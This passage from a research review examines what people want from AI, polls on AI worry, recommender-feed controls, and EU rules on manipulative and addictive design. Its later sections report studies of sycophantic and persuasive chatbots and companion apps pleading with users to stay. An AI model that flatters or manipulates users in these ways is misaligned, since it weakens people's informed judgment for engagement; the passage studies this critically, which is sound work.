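For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews and, unlike a questionnaire, can ask people what they mean. In one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic, researchers set the goals and questions for such projects, and Claude uses them to draft an interview guide.

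Hope and alarm tended to "coexist as tensions within each person", according to a passage Sim quotes in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*. One Israeli lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts, but wondered, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" In a companion study on economics, Anthropic reports that many users felt more productive and empowered at work but feared that AI would displace workers. Some of them found AI stifling or felt their employer had imposed it.

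How researchers ask about a fear may affect how common it looks. The newsletter Savvymonk reports that 21.9% of the people Claude interviewed were concerned about losing human autonomy and agency, and 16.3% about AI making people worse at thinking. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that winter, Anthropic (2026) found that 56% feared cognitive dependency, a very similar worry. The two groups were different, but people are also likely to agree with more fears on a questionnaire than they would mention in conversation.

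Follow-up questions can also change the answers. In Savvymonk's account, the largest group of hopes, at 18.8%, was for professional excellence. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes the most common answer as closer to "give me my life back". Both descriptions could be fair, since someone who asks for help with paperwork may want it to get home earlier. But an interviewer who keeps asking for the reasons behind an answer will tend to get grander answers, whether or not the person had them in mind at the start.

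The interviews also left out most people who avoid AI, because every participant had a Claude account and was willing to discuss AI with an AI interviewer. Some may have been more polite about Claude than they would have been with a human interviewer. More interviews of the same kind wouldn't correct either problem.

### Personal benefit and social worry in the polls

Polls with randomly selected participants give a better idea of what the public thinks. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five of them and leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to. As a reason, he cites an open poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

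In all five surveys, more Americans were negative than positive about AI, though the size of the gap depended on the question. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, while 37% chose the middle answer. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

Gottfried and colleagues asked people what they personally get out of AI, which these questions don't cover. Their survey gives the best comparison of personal benefit with social worry. The figures are percentages of all American adults.

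| Question | Helps or positive | Hurts or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of using chatbots on own productivity | 30% | 5% |
| Effect on how informed they are | 28% | 5% |
| Effect on own creativity | 21% | 11% |
| Effect on own relationships | 6% | 7% |
| Effect of AI on them personally over 20 years | 23% | 31% |
| Effect of AI on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% |

Only about half of American adults use chatbots, so the 30% who find them good for productivity are about six in ten users. The first four rows are about what chatbots do for their users now, while the last row is about all of AI over two decades, so comparing them doesn't show that people think AI is good for them and bad for everyone else.

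The last two rows make a fairer comparison because they differ only in who is affected. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by 24 percentage points for society and by 8 for oneself. People are more hopeful about their own future than about society's, but on balance not very hopeful about either. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a growing share of Americans also said AI does more harm than good in their daily lives.

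People can reasonably worry much more about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In a YouGov survey of Western countries, 45% to 66% of people, depending on the country, expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but 67% to 80% of workers weren't worried about their current job. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be mass unemployment, but nine workers in ten would have been right not to worry about their own jobs.

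People who use AI more tend to trust it more and worry less, according to a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). A Gallup scientist told Gault that nobody knows whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more. Young Americans are an exception. They stand out for their use of AI, but 48% of those under 30 expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

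People can use something and worry about it without being hypocritical, like the students who stayed on TikTok but would have paid for everyone to leave. Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 32 countries in which excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common, and increasingly the same people felt both.

### Influence that people don't notice

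People can't report an influence they haven't noticed. Most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment didn't notice the changes to their feeds that altered how they felt about the other party. People may also be pleased with an influence that harms them, as the high ratings for disempowering conversations suggest. Even in a long interview, these people could have described only a feed that seemed normal or a chatbot that helped.

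Diaries reduce forgetting, but Beacock and colleagues asked for noteworthy experiences. Someone who has accepted a chatbot's wording in every email for a year is unlikely to choose the latest email as one of her three experiences. People may therefore be least likely to write down steady, repeated influence.

People also tend to think that others are more easily swayed than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983, long before social media. They can't all be right, because the members of a group can't all be less easily influenced than the group's average. Survey respondents who say that AI is bad for society but fine for them may therefore be underestimating how much chatbots mislead them.

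This could explain some of the gap between personal and social worry in the polls, but there is no way to tell how much, because the questions about AI's effects over 20 years also cover jobs, privacy and anything else people have in mind. A retired man, for example, may have good reason to think his own income is safe. To measure the third-person effect with chatbots, researchers could ask people to predict how much a persuasive chatbot would change their own views and other people's, then have everyone talk to it and compare the predictions with the results.

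### What only the user can say

Users can report things that usage logs don't record. Travis, an American in Beacock and colleagues' study, was working out a simple sum when he felt the urge to ask a chatbot. He told himself he was "getting dumb" and did the sum in his head. No company has a record of this because he never opened the app, but it shows how strong his habit had become and that he could still resist it.

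Logs also leave out people's reasons. One woman in Yun and colleagues' study told Day about problems in her relationship that she kept from her friends. She explained that she didn't want her friends to form a bad impression, and that Day could take her secrets "to the grave". Her explanation suggests that she was trying to protect her friendships, although a researcher who read only the transcript might suspect that Day was replacing her friends. It doesn't prove that confiding in Day was good for her.

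People can also describe what they do with the time a chatbot saves. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, said that AI let her take two-hour lunches with colleagues instead of rushing back to her desk. Her chat history would show only that she was handing over more of her work. She worried about becoming too reliant on AI and thought it might one day make it harder to improve herself, but for now she preferred to have the longer lunches.

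## Trials of designs and rules meant to give users more control

Valerie would presumably like to keep her long lunches without coming to depend on AI. She can do that only if a designer can separate what saves her time from what makes her reliant. Designers have sometimes managed this, as with the tutoring chatbot in the Turkish maths lessons, which avoided most of the harm to learning. But teachers designed that chatbot for students who had no say in it. It is less clear whether adults can get a better balance when they themselves adjust the systems, or when laws make companies adjust them.

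### Asking people what they want to see

Feeds infer what people want from their behavior. Designs that ask people directly face a different problem, because people find it hard to describe what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 users of X describe a feed they would like. One asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was. Another asked for scores and injury reports but forgot to mention a preference for American leagues, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. Popowski and colleagues call this difficulty an "articulation gap".

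The researchers then randomly assigned some people to be interviewed by a chatbot about what the feed was for, which topics mattered and what the posts should be like. The others wrote a second description alone, after reading a short list of much the same things to consider. A language model picked posts from the social network Bluesky to fit each person's first and second descriptions, and participants compared the two feeds.

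| How people improved their description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with a chatbot | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Writing alone with a list | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped modestly, adding about one post people liked and removing about one they disliked out of the 20 they rated in each feed. The list had little effect, and many people who used it ended up with two similar feeds. The interview also seems to have made people fussier, because those who had it rated the posts in their first feed lower than the others rated theirs.

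This result gives little idea of whether people would prefer such a feed to the one on Instagram or X, because both feeds in the experiment followed people's own descriptions and neither ranked posts by engagement. People also saw each feed only once. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. Some of those who preferred their first feed found the new one "extremely repetitive". A Star Wars fan saw fewer posts about Star Wars after the interview, probably because the extra preferences diluted the main one.

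An interviewer also influences the preferences it collects. Participants often repeated the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues think such suggestions help form preferences as well as reveal them. One sports fan hadn't mentioned tone until the chatbot asked whether some excitement was acceptable. The fan then insisted on factual posts, and disliked the first feed because it contained so many opinions. The question gave the fan something to think about, so it wasn't manipulation by the working definition. But a company running the interview could suggest whatever kept people on its app, and users would remember asking for it.

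### Controls that people have and controls they might get

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, built a mock-up of TikTok with many more controls than the real app. Users could set how much the feed depended on their searches or their friends' activity, mix in random videos, and switch between saved modes for, say, work and relaxation. Labels showed which kind of data had most influenced each recommendation. Nineteen people, most of them students or technology workers, tried the mock-up and rated their control over it at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the recommender systems they normally used.

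The mock-up only simulated an app, so these ratings measure how much control people expected to have. Some participants said they would trust a platform more because the settings existed, even if they never used them. One said that having so many controls made her think less about companies selling her data and more about adjusting her feed. A company could therefore gain trust by adding settings that change very little.

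People also had mixed reactions to the mock-up's diary, which showed how their searches, follows and skipped videos had changed their recommendations. Five people found it informative, including one who compared it to an app that tracks spending, while five felt watched. The most common complaint was that people could read the diary but not correct it, which one participant said gave only an "illusion of control".

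Few of the 19 had explored the settings on their existing apps. Some didn't expect them to help, and others couldn't find them or didn't know they existed. The "Not interested" button is easier to find, and one person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) called it the most direct way to express dislike. Another found that pressing it removed closely related posts but left somewhat related ones, so she used it less. A third thought that using the button made the feed more varied and encouraged people to stay longer, in which case it benefits the company as well as giving users some control.

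The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for the largest platforms and has examined tools meant to limit time on their apps. Its announcement *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok's screen-time tools do not seem to help people cut down, because they are easy to dismiss. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes the same criticism of Meta's tools, including those Meta turns on by default for teenagers. Neither announcement gives figures, and both contain accusations that the companies can still answer.

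The criticism is still plausible, but the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did reduce use, perhaps because people had to set them a day ahead, before they were tempted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reflective self sets a limit the day before, whereas the impulsive self responds to a reminder that pops up between two videos.

### Chatbots that flatter less or disclose more

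A developer can make a chatbot less sycophantic by changing its training or, more cheaply, its instructions. Users don't always like the result. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot satisfied people less than the ordinary one, and a small majority in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison chose to keep the sycophantic version.

The other 45% chose a neutral or challenging version, so many people would probably use one if a company offered it. However, the people who would benefit most from disagreement may be the least likely to choose it. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister might pick the flattering version that evening, even if she would have picked another a week earlier. As with time limits, letting people choose in advance might help, but these experiments did not test that.

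Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to have limited effect. In Salvi and colleagues' study, labels made promoted books easier to spot but did not clearly change what people chose. In the election experiments, chatbots persuaded voters who knew the chatbots were trying to do so.

Disclosure may still be worth having. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that influence people know about isn't manipulation, even if it works just as well. A shopper who sees the label and buys the book anyway has had the chance to consider the sponsorship. Companies may be reluctant to disclose adverts, because disclosed adverts made people trust a chatbot less in *Ads that Talk Back*.

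People could also learn to monitor their own thinking. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, are concerned about "drift", a gradual and often unnoticed change in what someone believes or does after many conversations with AI. They propose simple rules for four moments when people could catch it. Applied to the woman who asked for a message to her partner, the rules might look like this:

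- Before starting, she decides whether she wants the chatbot to advise her or only to help with the wording.
- When a reply makes her feel sure of herself, she asks for the strongest argument against it.
- If she notices that she keeps rephrasing the same question, she stops or asks for alternatives.
- Before sending anything important, she waits for a set time and checks her reasons with someone else.

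Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose these rules but do not report a trial of them. People would have to catch a change they don't notice. The rules partly avoid this difficulty by relying on things that are easier to see, since a person can count how often she has rephrased a question without knowing how the answers have affected her. Chandra and colleagues' simulations provide some indirect support, because a simulated user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic was less likely to end up with a false belief. But unlike real people, simulated users never forget a rule or get tired of it. A compulsory delay might also have given the woman, who had already put off her message for a week, a reason to put it off for another.

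### What EU law requires

The EU has some of the most detailed rules on these practices, but several of the most relevant ones are still proposals.

| Rule | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans some harmful manipulation by AI systems | Has applied since February 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Makes very large platforms offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | In force |
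| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their design | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta |
| Digital Fairness Act, Articles 10 and 17 | Would ban manipulative interfaces and require an off switch for addictive features | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

The AI Act's ban is narrower than it sounds. Roughly, an AI system breaks it only if all of these are true:

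- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision;
- as a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made; and
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Thirty-five extra minutes of funny videos would almost certainly not meet the last condition, and neither would a sponsored e-book that its buyer still wants after learning about the sponsorship. A chatbot that encouraged someone to harm himself could meet it, but a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot had used a manipulative or deceptive technique. Unintended sycophancy is a hard case because an effect is enough to meet the second condition, but a company could argue that the word "purposefully" in the first excludes it.

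The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services that at least 10% of the EU's population visit every month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and is less concerned with individual acts of manipulation. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a very large search engine, so the rules now cover more than feeds and ordinary search results.

Platforms on the list must offer at least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling, which means using personal data to predict what each user will like. One example is a feed of the newest posts from followed accounts. Companies don't have to make this version the default, and they can make it inconvenient to use. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in 2025 over users' right to choose their timeline. Its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan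 Meta* (2026) reports that the group won twice, then spent months using Meta's apps to check whether the company was obeying the court's orders.

The right to such a feed probably increases people's sense of control more than it changes their opinions, since switching off the algorithm did not detectably change political attitudes on Facebook or Instagram, or reverse the algorithm's effects on X. However, participants in those experiments didn't choose the change, and people who ask for a different feed may use it differently.

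### Action against addictive design

In 2026 the Commission began to challenge the design of feeds directly. It announced preliminary findings on addictive design against TikTok in February and against Meta in July. On 6 November it accused TikTok of failing to deal with the "rabbit hole effect", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The concern, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, is that the feed repeatedly recommends similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

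If the Commission confirms its findings against Meta, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis for this is open to challenge and that the announcement is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. Nobody can yet measure how the changes would affect people's use of the apps, because Meta hasn't had to make them.

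The proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply more broadly, to every business that sells to consumers in the EU. It and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Services would have to let people turn off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). These features include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and some interactions with AI.

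The proposal also treats a user's decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. It matters for feeds, where people give their time and may never buy anything. A companion app's pleas for its user to stay would then count as attempts to influence a commercial decision.

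The text covers short-term vulnerability more narrowly, in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A bereavement might qualify, but ordinary tiredness at eleven at night, when many people lose track of time on a feed, probably wouldn't.

In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. This forecast covers the whole package, which also deals with subscriptions and games. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to agree on the law, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

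### Who has to do the work

Many people never use the controls they have. Most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had stayed on the algorithmic feed, although they could have switched. Some may have chosen to stay because they preferred it. Low use can also reflect poor controls. Most people did use Allcott and colleagues' time limits when the researchers put the tool on their phones. People can also use controls that others have designed. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. But people who join studies or choose Bluesky may care more about control than most people do.

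A more serious objection is that choice can shift responsibility from companies to users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares the proposed off switch to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. People's frustration with the banners then became an argument for weakening privacy law. She also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence against claims of manipulation. Her organisation, European Digital Rights, campaigns for stricter rules, but some users agree with the general point. Five of Wu and colleagues' 19 participants thought users alone shouldn't be responsible for making people aware of the control they have. The Commission itself criticises Meta's parental controls because they work only for parents with enough time and technical knowledge.

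Giving users more choice doesn't have to replace companies' other duties. The proposal would also ban ten deceptive designs, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and Article 29 would ban designs that undermine the new obligations. A company that hid the off switch behind six menus could be breaking the law. Much depends on enforcement, since Domínguez de Olazábal points out that companies still use many deceptive designs that existing law already prohibits.

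She would prefer the law to turn these features off until people ask for them. The Commission considered and rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. That is hard to reconcile with its suggestion in July that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The difference may be that the case against Meta concerns one company and its particular risks, while the new law would cover every online service in the EU, including small ones that nobody finds hard to leave.

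Critics could call default protection paternalistic because it assumes that adults can't decide how to spend an evening. One of Wu and colleagues' participants recommended that platforms and policymakers guide users as adults guide children. Defenders of default protection usually reply that people can still choose a different setting, and that the company had already chosen for them when it turned autoplay on. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. That figure excludes respondents who didn't support action, so it doesn't measure what the public wants.

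The reply works for autoplay, which anyone could turn back on. It works less well for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system, because users couldn't restore the old ranking unless the company kept it as an option. Without that option, regulators would be deciding what a good feed looks like, and people who preferred the old one would lose it. Keeping the old ranking available on request would address most of this objection and produce better evidence than anyone has now. If most people asked for the old feed back without being nagged, it would be much harder to argue that they had only ever been stuck with it.
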